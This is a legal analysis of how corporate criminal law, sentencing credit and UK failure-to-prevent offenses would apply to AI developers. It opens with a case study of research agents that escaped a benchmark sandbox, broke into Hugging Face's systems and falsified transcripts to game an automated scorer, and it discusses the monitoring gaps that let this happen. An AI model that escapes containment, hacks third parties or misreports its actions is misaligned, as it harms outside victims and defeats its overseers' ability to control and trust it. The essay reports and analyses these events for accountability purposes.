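OpenAI cannot claim that an escape was unimaginable, since it built the test environment partly to prevent unauthorized traffic to outside networks. Its Preparedness Framework also covered cyberattacks. But OpenAI misjudged how likely an escape was and how far the agents would go. KION quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

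That might have been an honest mistake in April, but it is harder to excuse after the warnings. By 7 July OpenAI had evidence that agents in this test had taken control of one of its internal services, which was reason enough to reassess the risk. Responders treated the problem as a set of security holes to close. They could also have asked whether the agents would look for new ones, as the agents did.

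The design of the test made this more likely. According to OpenAI, none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that will not give up on an impossible task has a strong reason to cheat. OpenAI already had the scores, so it could have removed those tasks or given agents an acceptable way to stop.

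### Rules and approval for internal tests

The Preparedness Framework is hard to apply to this incident. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so only the framework's "Critical" threshold would clearly have required safeguards. To reach that threshold for cyberattacks, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

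A prosecutor could argue that the agents came close to doing that, and that OpenAI should have treated the model as possibly "Critical" once it saw what they had done in June. OpenAI could reply that breaking into a few systems is not the same as being able to break into many hardened ones, and that it was running the benchmark to find out how capable the model was. Both arguments are reasonable. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not obvious that running a benchmark counts as using an agent.

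Reducing the safeguards was defensible in itself. If a model refuses every hacking task, the developer learns little about what a criminal could get it to do after removing the refusals. But with the refusals gone, OpenAI relied on containment and monitoring to protect everyone else, and its monitoring was incomplete. It already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but it did not run that software on these tests.

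OpenAI calculated that the version of the software in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably slightly generous, because OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight. Still, the company had a relevant precaution and did not apply it where the danger was greatest. That resembles the tugboat owners' failure to supply working radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, except that OpenAI already had the technology.

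OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Using that full setup might have distorted the benchmark, though a plain instruction not to touch outside systems probably would not have.

The lack of information about who approved these decisions is more serious for a compliance case. OpenAI describes the test as routine, and no public account identifies who authorized the reduced safeguards, who accepted the advice of 27 June or who decided to resume testing on 7 July. A prosecutor would view the case very differently if a senior safety official had reviewed each decision than if an engineer had restarted the test without asking anybody. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can stop a run and who must approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear enough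 before.

It is also unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings before the incident. OpenAI briefed the committee regularly only afterward.

### Detection and escalation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents got in over the weekend of 11–12 July, and by 16 July Hugging Face had contained the attack, closed the flaws and published its disclosure. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, nine days after they first entered Hugging Face's systems.

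OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, giving the company two chances to stop the test before the agents reached Hugging Face. The failure was in how people responded to the alerts. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen agents using one in late May.

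This is a familiar compliance problem, in which one department sees a warning but it doesn't reach the department with the power to act on it. Prosecutors applying the ECCP would ask whether OpenAI had a rule about which model behavior staff must report, to whom and how quickly. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the company has acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated the early signs, so it would be hard to call this part of the program effective in practice.

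### Voluntary disclosure

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and the public the next day. It also revealed that a secret research model was responsible, which Hugging Face had not known.

Prosecutors give the most credit to companies that come forward before the government is likely to find out. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. According to OpenAI, when the two companies shared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services in its own investigation. Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI soon, even if OpenAI had said nothing.

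OpenAI's best argument is that it did not know this when it made contact, so the threat of exposure could not have motivated the call. A prosecutor could accept that the company acted in good faith and still conclude that the disclosure came too late to earn full credit. OpenAI's blog post also does not count as a report to the Justice Department, and the company is not publicly known to have made such a report. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, a spokesman said in August only that the company would share its technical report with "relevant government authorities".

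In the assumed case, OpenAI would also have to disclose that a manager had known about the models' misbehavior and decided to let it happen. Announcing only the misbehavior would not disclose the crime.

### Records of the attack

OpenAI does fairly well on the December 2026 memo's question of whether independent people can reconstruct what AI agents did. It gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they produced a detailed account after a total of six days at its offices. Hugging Face had separately reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Some credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, which is good evidence that the two sets of records describe the same attack.

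But the agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported some of the agent's actions. All the falsification they saw was small and seemed aimed at the benchmark's automated scorer, not human investigators. This should still concern a developer that relies on an agent's own transcript as its main record. Logs that the agent cannot alter, or that another company holds, are much safer.

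The outside investigation was also narrow. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the training runs in May, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their evidence can therefore show what the agents did that week, but not what managers knew beforehand.

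Duball notes that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later fired had been its contact with METR and Redwood on this review. That does not show retaliation, but a prosecutor would want to interview that researcher early, since few people would know better what METR and Redwood had asked for and received.

### Correcting the causes

OpenAI did best on these criteria in its response after 20 July. It stopped the benchmark, shut down the research model and restricted access to it, and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Delaying its main product is expensive for an AI company, so a prosecutor would have reason to take the response seriously.

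The new controls also match the failures fairly well. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 27 June, responders could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, they must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It is unknown whether the new rule works, because no outside investigator has publicly tested it. The 100 notices that OpenAI had sent by 30 September show how much misbehavior its earlier controls had missed. Those notices may mostly concern older incidents, which would make them evidence of a thorough search rather than continuing failure.

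OpenAI has explained the models' behavior in far more depth than its employees' decisions. Its postmortem covers why agents cheat, persist and cooperate, but it has only a few paragraphs on the signals employees missed, and the review of those was still under way in August. Under the ECCP, a root-cause analysis would have to establish why the responders thought the test could continue, whether a deadline influenced them, and whether anyone objected. If a manager had knowingly let the break-ins happen, as the exercise assumes, OpenAI would also have to discipline that manager and anyone who had deliberately ignored the break-ins, even if it improved its monitoring software.

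## What a good framework could change in charging, settlement and fines

Suppose an employee committed a crime even though the developer's framework, together with the rest of its compliance program, passed every part of the test. The program would probably be most useful before any charges, by helping the company find the crime early enough to report it. After a conviction, credit for an effective program can cut a fine by 60% or more. But a company can easily lose that credit, and according to the Sentencing Commission's figures, only 13 organizations have received it since fiscal year 1992.

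### Three tracks for charging and settlement

Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the Corporate Enforcement Policy replaced the separate policies of the Justice Department's components and US attorneys' offices. A developer would therefore face the same policy in a fraud, hacking or export case. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) finds the policy largely consistent with the version the Criminal Division was already using.

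| Track | Which companies qualify | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | Those that voluntarily report the crime, cooperate fully and put things right in time, with no aggravating circumstances | No charges, though they must give up their profits from the crime and compensate victims |
| "Near miss" | Those that cooperate fully and put things right, but whose report does not count as voluntary or whose case has aggravating circumstances | A non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and 50–75% off the penalty |
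| Other cases | Everyone else | Whatever prosecutors think appropriate |

Aggravating circumstances include serious harm, widespread involvement within the company and a record of similar misconduct. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that prosecutors look more broadly at a company's past under the new policy. A company can also lose the near-miss terms if the circumstances are particularly egregious, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

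A report counts as voluntary only if it reaches the Justice Department before the department knows about the misconduct and before exposure or investigation is an imminent threat. The company must also come forward reasonably soon after it learns of the crime, and must not already have a duty to tell the department. An incident report to California under SB 53 would not be enough, because it goes to a state office.

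Under the 2025 version of the Criminal Division's policy, a company could still qualify for a declination after a whistleblower had gone to the department, as long as the whistleblower had also reported internally and the company self-reported within 120 days of that internal report. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory describes the 2026 timing rules as "refined" and advises companies to investigate and decide quickly.

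### Where the quality of the program matters

A declination does not require a company to have had a good program when the crime happened, so a company with a poor one could still qualify if it happened to find the crime, reported it and then fixed the program. But a company is much more likely to find a crime early if its monitoring and hotline work, so a good program improves its chances of reaching the most lenient track.

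The program matters more directly when prosecutors decide whether the company has fixed what went wrong. A developer with clear records and a tested reporting system would have less to build in the few months before a settlement. A developer with only a safety framework would have to use those months to add controls on sales claims or exports and show that they work.

Program quality also affects whether prosecutors impose a monitor, an outsider whom the company pays to check that it carries out its reforms. Debevoise reports that the department is moving away from monitors and will not require one for a company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates. The department makes no such promise to companies on the discretionary track. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 guidance on monitors, prosecutors consider how well the company's program works, whether the company can test its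 own controls, and whether another part of government already oversees the company.

An AI developer would do badly on that last point because the United States has no federal regulator for frontier models. Independent audits of its controls would therefore be especially useful. Most developers would try to avoid a monitor, who might need to see unreleased models and the company's security details.

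Outside the two lenient tracks, prosecutors choose between a non-prosecution agreement, a deferred prosecution agreement (in which they file charges but postpone the case while the company reforms) and a guilty plea. For a large developer, this choice could easily matter more than the fine, because federal agencies can bar a convicted company from government contracts. Under long-standing purchasing rules, officials deciding whether to bar a company consider whether it had effective internal controls at the time of the misconduct.

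### A worked example of a fine

Suppose a junior salesperson falsely tells a federal agency that outside experts have tested a model for dangerous behavior, and the claim brings the developer $20 million in extra profit.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a table amount based on the seriousness of the offense. The Commission illustrates gain with a similar case, in which a defense contractor skips required product tests and its gain is the money it saved. This example assumes that the $20 million profit is the largest of the three amounts, which makes it the base fine.

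The judge then works out the culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points, and the judge adds points for things like senior involvement and subtracts them for an effective program or cooperation. The final score sets a minimum and maximum multiplier. At 5 points, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the fine range is $20–40 million. At 2 points, they are 0.4 and 0.8, and at 0 or below, they are 0.05 and 0.2.

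| Circumstances | Culpability score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | $20–40 million |
| Effective program | 5 − 3 = 2 | $8–16 million |
| Someone else reported first; company cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 2 = 3 | $12–24 million |
| The same, with an effective program | 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 | $1–4 million |
| Company reported promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 5 = 0 | $1–4 million |
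| The same, with an effective program | 5 − 5 − 3 = −3 | $1–4 million |
| Senior people took part, at a company with 5,000 or more employees | 5 + 5 = 10 | $40–80 million |

The program reduces the fine most when the company did not report the crime first. If a whistleblower reports it first, program credit lowers the fine range from $12–24 million to $1–4 million. If the company reported first, cooperated and accepted responsibility, its score is already 0, and program credit cannot lower the range further. A judge can still consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within the range, so the program might save the company up to $3 million.

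For this reason, the strongest financial argument for a compliance program is that it helps the company find and report crimes. Once the company has found and reported a crime, the judge's opinion of the program has little effect on the fine.

The discounts in the Corporate Enforcement Policy apply to the low end of the Guidelines range. A company on the near-miss track with a range of $12–24 million would start from $12 million and pay $3–6 million. If prosecutors also agreed that it had an effective program, it would start from $1 million and pay $250,000–500,000.

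None of this lets the company keep the money it made. The judge must add to the fine any gain the company has not paid back and will not pay back in another way, such as by compensating victims. In the example, even a company with the minimum fine of $1 million would pay about $21 million in total. A separate statute generally caps fines at twice the gross gain or loss, or $500,000 per felony count if that is more. With a gain of $20 million and no larger loss, the cap would be about $40 million, so the judge probably could not impose a fine in the upper part of the $40–80 million range.

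The Commission has raised the table amounts for inflation. Under its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which take effect on 1 November 2026, a base fine of $20 million corresponds to offense level 29. For crimes committed between November 2015 and that date, it still corresponds to level 30. The change does not matter when the company's gain sets the base fine, and it does not affect the multipliers in the example.

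The formula would cover a fraud case and most hacking cases, but not export violations. For those, the judge sets the fine under general sentencing statutes, which still require the judge to consider what the company did to discipline the people responsible and prevent a repeat. A good program could therefore lower the fine in an export case too, but nobody could calculate in advance by how much.

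### How a company loses the credit

A company loses program credit if it unreasonably delays reporting a crime after learning about it. It may take a reasonable time to investigate, and it does not have to report if it reasonably concludes, from what it knows at the time, that no crime took place.

That second allowance could matter a lot to AI developers. A developer whose model unexpectedly broke into another company's server could often reasonably decide that it had no offense to report. The developer would have to reconsider if it later found messages showing that a manager knew about the break-in and let it continue.

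The delay rule also makes the $8–16 million range less common than it looks, because a company that knew about the crime and stayed silent would lose the credit. To get that range, a company would usually have to learn of the crime from the government or very shortly before, and then convince the judge that its program was generally effective even though it had missed the crime.

Senior involvement is the other main obstacle. The company generally loses the credit if any of its high-level personnel took part in the crime, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it. The same applies to the head of the unit where the crime happened, if the unit has at least 200 employees, and to anyone responsible for the compliance program. High-level personnel include heads of major departments and people who own a substantial share of the company, so many founders would count.

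Willful ignorance under the Guidelines is also easier to show than willful blindness at trial. It requires only that a person failed to investigate despite knowing things that would have led a reasonable person to do so. An executive who received a complaint that a safety claim was false and never followed it up might qualify, even without trying to avoid the truth.

Below that level are people with "substantial authority", such as sales managers and employees who can negotiate important contracts. If one of them was involved, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can rebut this with evidence. Their involvement also adds 2 points to the score if the company has 50 or more employees. If the salesperson in the example had been a sales manager, the range would have started at $28–56 million instead of $20–40 million. A salesperson trusted to negotiate a large federal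 contract might well count as having substantial authority, so the developer could easily end up with the higher range.

There is a narrow exception to the rules on senior involvement. The company can keep the credit if it meets four conditions:

- The people who run the program day to day have express authority to go to the board in person, promptly about any possible crime and at least once a year about how the program is working.
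- The program detected the crime before anyone outside the company did, or was reasonably likely to.
- The company promptly reported the crime to the authorities.
- Nobody with day-to-day responsibility for the program took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

A very good program would most clearly lower the fine through this exception. Suppose a senior executive at a company with 5,000 employees had made the false claim about the test. The score would start at 10. Prompt reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility would bring it down to 5, for a fine range of $20–40 million. If the company also met the four conditions, it could subtract another 3 points, which would lower the range to $8–16 million.

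The Responsible Scaling Officer's double role could make the exception hard for Anthropic to use. If a judge regarded the framework as part of the compliance program, Anthropic could lose both the credit and the exception over a false statement that the officer knew about. A separate compliance chief with no role in releases would reduce that risk. In the hypothetical version of the Hugging Face case, where a manager let the break-ins continue, OpenAI could not have used the exception because the victim discovered them first.

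A company that meets only some of the conditions for credit may still get a lower fine, because the judge should consider partial compliance when choosing a fine within the range. In the example, this could change the fine by up to $20 million, although the Guidelines give no formula for it. A framework with good testing and board oversight but poor controls on sales claims might earn this partial credit.

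A compliance program matters at sentencing even if the company built it after the crime. Under the Guidelines, a judge must put a company with 50 or more employees on probation if it has no effective program at sentencing. In fiscal year 2025, judges put 76% of sentenced organizations on probation and ordered 16% to develop a program, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

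### How often courts have given the credit

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in fiscal years 1992 to 2021, and that only 11 received the reduction for an effective compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's figures for 2022 to 2025 add two more, one in 2023 and one in 2025. The total is 13 out of 5,348 organizations, or about one in 400.

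This understates an eligible company's chances, because most sentences do not involve the fine formula. In the last four of those years, judges used the formula for 147 organizations and gave the credit to two of them, which is still only 1.4%.

The reduction for reporting first is also rare. In the first thirty years, 1.5% of organizations received it, and none did in 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. The 2-point reduction for cooperation is much more common. In 2025, 15 of the 36 organizations sentenced under the formula received it.

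Most of these organizations are very different from a frontier developer. Grilli and colleagues found that about 70% had fewer than 50 employees and almost 90% had no compliance program at all. In 2025, two-thirds of those sentenced under the formula received extra points because someone with substantial authority was involved, and that involvement would have made credit for a compliance program difficult or impossible to get.

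The figures also leave out companies that were never convicted. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, told the Commission that its picture of corporate crime is incomplete because the Justice Department routinely ends cases with deferred or non-prosecution agreements. If prosecutors decline to charge companies with good programs, the companies that reach sentencing will mostly be those with bad ones. Thirteen cases are therefore compatible with programs having a large effect on charging.

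They are also consistent with programs having very little effect. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many companies with good programs committed crimes and how prosecutors treated those companies, and nobody has complete figures for that.

The best-known individual case is Morgan Stanley's. In 2012 Garth Peterson, a managing director at the bank's real estate business in China, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade its internal controls. The Justice Department declined to charge the bank, noting that Morgan Stanley had trained Peterson on the foreign bribery law seven times and reminded him to obey it at least 35 times. The bank had also reported the misconduct and cooperated, so it is hard to tell how much its compliance program contributed to the leniency.

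### Whether the credit rewards cosmetic compliance

Peterson broke the rules despite seven training sessions, which could also support the main criticism of program credit. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance programs deter misconduct, and that many are largely window dressing that companies use to look legitimate and reduce their legal liability. She argued that if courts and prosecutors reward such programs, companies will spend a lot on programs that do not work, and the law will deter less crime.

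Outsiders can easily count policies, training sessions and committee meetings, but they struggle to tell whether any of them changed what employees did. Enron had a 64-page code of ethics. A frontier developer could similarly show a prosecutor a long framework and hundreds of pages of risk reports, and a prosecutor with little technical knowledge might be too impressed by them.

The main reply is that companies need some reason to look for their own crimes. Jennifer Arlen, another law professor, pointed out in 1994 that holding companies strictly liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring. Monitoring uncovers more crimes, and a company may then be punished for ones the government would otherwise have missed, a risk that leniency offsets.

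In the worked example, leniency makes reporting much less expensive, but it might not be enough to persuade the company to report. Suppose the company finds the false claim and thinks there is a 10% chance that the government will ever discover it. If the company stays silent and gets caught, it loses its $20 million gain and pays a fine of perhaps $30 million, so silence has an expected cost of about $5 million. Reporting would cost the full $50 million without leniency and about $22.5 million with the 5-point reduction. Even with the reduction, a company that cared only about money would keep quiet unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 45%.

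A declination would save it only the remaining $2.5 million and spare it the considerable damage of a conviction. Whistleblower rewards and good records probably change the calculation more, because they make discovery more likely. AI developers keep detailed logs and employ people who are unusually willing to criticize them in public, so their executives would be unwise to assume that the chance of discovery is only 10%.

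A second reply is that the rules already exclude most cosmetic programs. The sentencing figures do not suggest that judges grant the credit too easily, and the rules on delay and senior involvement exclude many of the worst cases. This reply is less convincing for charging decisions, where prosecutors have more discretion and explain themselves less. Krawiec's criticism therefore applies more to prosecutors than to judges.

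Prosecutors could avoid much of the risk of crediting a framework that exists only for show by giving more weight to controls that cost the company money. Stopping a major training run for weeks, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, is much more expensive than publishing a threshold. Records showing that compliance staff blocked a profitable sale or corrected an executive's claim about a test would also be hard to fake.

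But cost shows only that the company was serious about the problem it spent the money on. A developer could sincerely try to prevent engineered pandemics while doing almost nothing to prevent fraud. In a fraud case, its framework would be cosmetic in Krawiec's sense, even though nobody wrote it to deceive.

### State prosecutors

A federal declination also does not protect a company from state charges, because the Corporate Enforcement Policy does not bind state prosecutors. A state and the federal government can even both prosecute the same conduct under the Supreme Court's long-standing rule on separate sovereigns, which it reaffirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019).

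A developer that reports itself to the Justice Department might earn a federal declination, but state investigators could learn of the crime from the report or the publicity around it. The developer's lawyers would therefore need to consider states such as California, Florida and Delaware before making the report. They could approach the states at the same time as the Department and ask for a joint settlement.

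## What a framework could prove at trial

A company that wants leniency will show prosecutors its framework. If the case goes to trial, the prosecutors may show the same framework to the jury, because it can help prove what managers knew about a danger. Good precautions are not a defense to most crimes in the United States, but they are a complete defense to one recent fraud offense in the United Kingdom, and a similar offense covering AI has been proposed.

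### Willful blindness

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a patented deep fryer. It chose to copy a model sold overseas, which had no US patent markings, and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him its product was a copy.

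To prove willful blindness, prosecutors must show that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This is harder to prove than recklessness, which requires only that a person knew of a substantial and unjustified risk. Negligence applies when a person should have known of the risk but did not.

The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk, because a known risk may be quite unlikely and an indifferent person may make no effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost, since its silence toward its own lawyer was good evidence of willful blindness.

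AI developers sometimes add safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This shows that they recognized a risk, but not that anyone thought a crossing was highly probable. A prosecutor would have a much better case if seven of ten planned tests had pointed to a crossing and a manager had canceled the other three to keep the final report inconclusive.

A developer that had never tested the model, and had no particular reason to suspect it, would not be willfully blind at all.

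### Collective knowledge

In a large company, one employee may know about a failed test while another makes the decision that depends on it. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could exploit this by dividing the work so that no single employee had full knowledge of the illegal acts.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known response to the problem of knowledge divided among employees. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several smaller checks at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but filed no reports. According to the opinion on OpenJurist, the trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved the instruction and upheld the conviction.

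The jury could also find that the bank had acted willfully if the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To decide this, the judge told jurors to consider how the bank trained and checked its staff, and how it carried out its stated policies. An internal memo and a branch manual helped prove that the bank understood the rule. A prosecutor could use a safety framework similarly, by comparing the company's written policy with what its staff did.

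But courts have been much less willing to find guilty intent by adding up what different employees knew. Suppose a salesperson certifies to a federal agency that outside experts have tested a model. A researcher knows the experts canceled, but has never heard of the certification. The company arguably "knew" both facts, yet neither employee lied. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) concludes that courts have generally refused to convict a company by combining innocent employees' knowledge in this way. Even in *Bank of New England*, a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and deliberately did not report one because it was made by a good customer.

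The federal trial court that covers San Francisco considered the question when prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) with violating pipeline safety rules. In 2015 the judge let the indictment stand, although prosecutors had told the grand jury it could consider the actions of all employees together. But at trial, the judge told jurors that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Nyquist and colleagues add that the older cases behind the 2015 ruling involved a specific regulatory duty that the company had deliberately disregarded. No federal statute imposes such a duty on frontier developers, so those cases would be hard to use against them.

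The Justice Department also seems to be losing interest in the theory. In December 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said prosecutors should generally seek a corporate criminal resolution only if they could also charge an individual. That policy could change before the time limit for charging today's conduct runs out. A company that deliberately kept test results from its sales staff would still be at risk, because a prosecutor could treat the separation as evidence of a guilty mind.

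### A skipped safeguard

Suppose a framework requires a filter on biological questions for any model that gives novices substantial help with weapons. In March the developer's own evaluation shows that a new model gives such help. The filter isn't ready by April, and the developer releases the model without it. In June a customer uses the model to make a toxin and kills five people.

The developer's criminal exposure would depend heavily on what the manager who approved the release knew.

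| What the manager did | Likely state of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the result and released the model anyway | Knowledge of the danger | Possible state homicide charge; fraud if the manager also told customers the filter was running |
| Expected a bad result and told staff not to send it | Willful blindness | Much the same |
| Never received it, because the testers did not know about the release | None beyond collective knowledge | Probably no serious charge, but evidence of a poor compliance program |
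| Misread the result as a pass | Negligence | Mostly civil liability |

Even the manager who read the result would not be an accomplice to the killings, because an accomplice must want them to happen. A state prosecutor would have a better chance with a homicide charge based on recklessness or criminal negligence.

Just Security shows that such cases are difficult. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. The California case *People v. Knoller*, by contrast, involved a woman whose dogs killed a neighbor after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. Just Security suggests that a developer would probably have to ignore similarly specific warnings to be convicted.

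Companies are sometimes convicted of homicide. In 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its poorly maintained equipment started a wildfire.

The framework would help the prosecutor in the toxin case. Normally a prosecutor has to persuade jurors that the risk was substantial and that a careful company would have done more. Here the developer had already written down which ability was too dangerous to release without a filter, and had found that ability in its own test.

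The defense would still have good arguments. The customer's deliberate crime might break the chain of causation between the release and the deaths, and the filter might not have stopped this customer. The developer could also argue that it had set the threshold cautiously, well below the level at which it expected anyone to die. That argument would be more persuasive if the developer had written down this reasoning before the release.

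### When a safety promise becomes fraud

Federal wire fraud requires an intent to defraud and a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood, meaning one that could influence the recipient's decision. A broken safety promise does not prove fraud by itself, because the person who made it may have meant to keep it.

The Second Circuit applied that rule in 2016 when it threw out a $1.27 billion civil penalty over mortgages sold by the lender Countrywide. The government had shown that Countrywide knowingly sold loans below the quality its contracts promised, but not that it already intended to break the promise when it signed. A developer that sincerely promised in January to run an outside test but skipped it in June would have a similar defense. It would lose that defense if someone then told the customer in writing that the test had taken place, knowing it had not.

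If the developer never meant to run the test, prosecutors could prove fraud without showing that the customer lost money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won public work partly by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but used that business only to pass paperwork through. The contractor argued that it had done the painting the government paid for, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions. On this reasoning, a developer that won a federal contract with an insincere promise to follow its framework could be guilty even if the model worked perfectly.

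Vague promises carry less risk of fraud liability than specific ones. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a securities suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which the chief executive had allegedly violated, because it considered the code aspirational. A court might also consider xAI's list of procedures it "may utilize" aspirational, but it would be less likely to see a promise to run a particular test before every release that way. Fraud law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, although SB 53 limits how vague the largest developers can be and separately penalizes false statements about compliance.

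### Good faith and the cost of candor

The same records can help the defense. An executive who honestly believed a safety claim did not intend to defraud anyone, and a dated memo explaining the evidence for the claim is much more convincing than the executive's recollection three years later. Records of a careful debate about a risk also make it harder to argue that managers consciously disregarded it.

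*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation can reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. It relies partly on research in the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records help operators reduce theirs. But an operator with good records probably also runs a safer plant, so the records may not account for all of the benefit. Records of a problem that nobody fixed would increase legal exposure.

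Developers might therefore test less, or have lawyers run the tests to try to keep the results confidential. The Ninth Circuit was skeptical of a similar argument in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), when a cruise company tried to withhold routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. The court thought companies had plenty of other reasons to conduct such reviews, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow them.

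This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer that skips a biological weapons test may go years without visible harm, while a cruise company that ignores a slippery deck will soon have injured passengers. In the toxin example, the March evaluation turns a possible case of negligence into one of knowledge. A developer that had run no test might be in a better position at trial, even though it had behaved worse.

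One solution is to make it legally risky not to test, too. An offense of failing to prevent harm does this, because a company that never looked for the danger would struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions.

### The UK offense of failure to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes a large organization guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or, in some cases, its clients. Associated people include employees, agents, subsidiaries and others who perform services for the organization. An organization is large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The penalty is a fine, with no upper limit in the most serious cases.

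Prosecutors need not show that managers ordered the fraud or knew about it, according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024). The organization avoids conviction if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud when the fraud happened, or that it was reasonable to have none. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Prosecutors must still prove the underlying fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

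The UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* bases reasonable procedures on six principles: top-level commitment, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. A company may sometimes reasonably decide to do nothing about a particular risk, but it should record the decision and who made it. Having no risk assessment will rarely be reasonable, and a court may reject an assessment that is out of date.

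Companies that depart from the guidance do not automatically lose the defense, but Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* advises that they will need to explain the departure with evidence.

The offense could already affect US developers. In one of the government's examples, a manager at an international testing company's overseas laboratory fakes the efficiency tests on a British company's heaters so that they qualify for UK grants. The testing company could be guilty in the UK even though the laboratory has no facilities there. If an employee in San Francisco faked a model's safety results to win a British customer, the developer could face similar liability.

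Nobody knows how strictly courts will apply the defense. The offense took effect on 1 September 2025, and Trowers & Hamlins found no reported prosecutions or deferred prosecution agreements nearly a year later. The closest guide is a 2018 case under the UK's older offense of failure to prevent bribery, which has a similar defense. Skansen, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, argued that such a small business did not need elaborate controls, but the jury convicted it.

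### Slabe's proposal for an AI offense

Section 199 covers fraud by people. It probably would not apply if an AI agent deceived a customer without any human intending it, because software is not a legal person.

US law has the same gap. A Mondaq article gives the hypothetical example of a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximize the hospital's income without breaking the law. The agent later starts overcharging the government to keep the hospital open. No employee knowingly committed fraud, so there would be no guilty mind to attribute to the hospital.

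Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who previously worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, wants Congress to fill the gap with a new offense. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, would require prosecutors to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system, including for internal use.

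The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Prosecutors would not have to show what the AI intended or fit its behavior to the elements of an existing crime.

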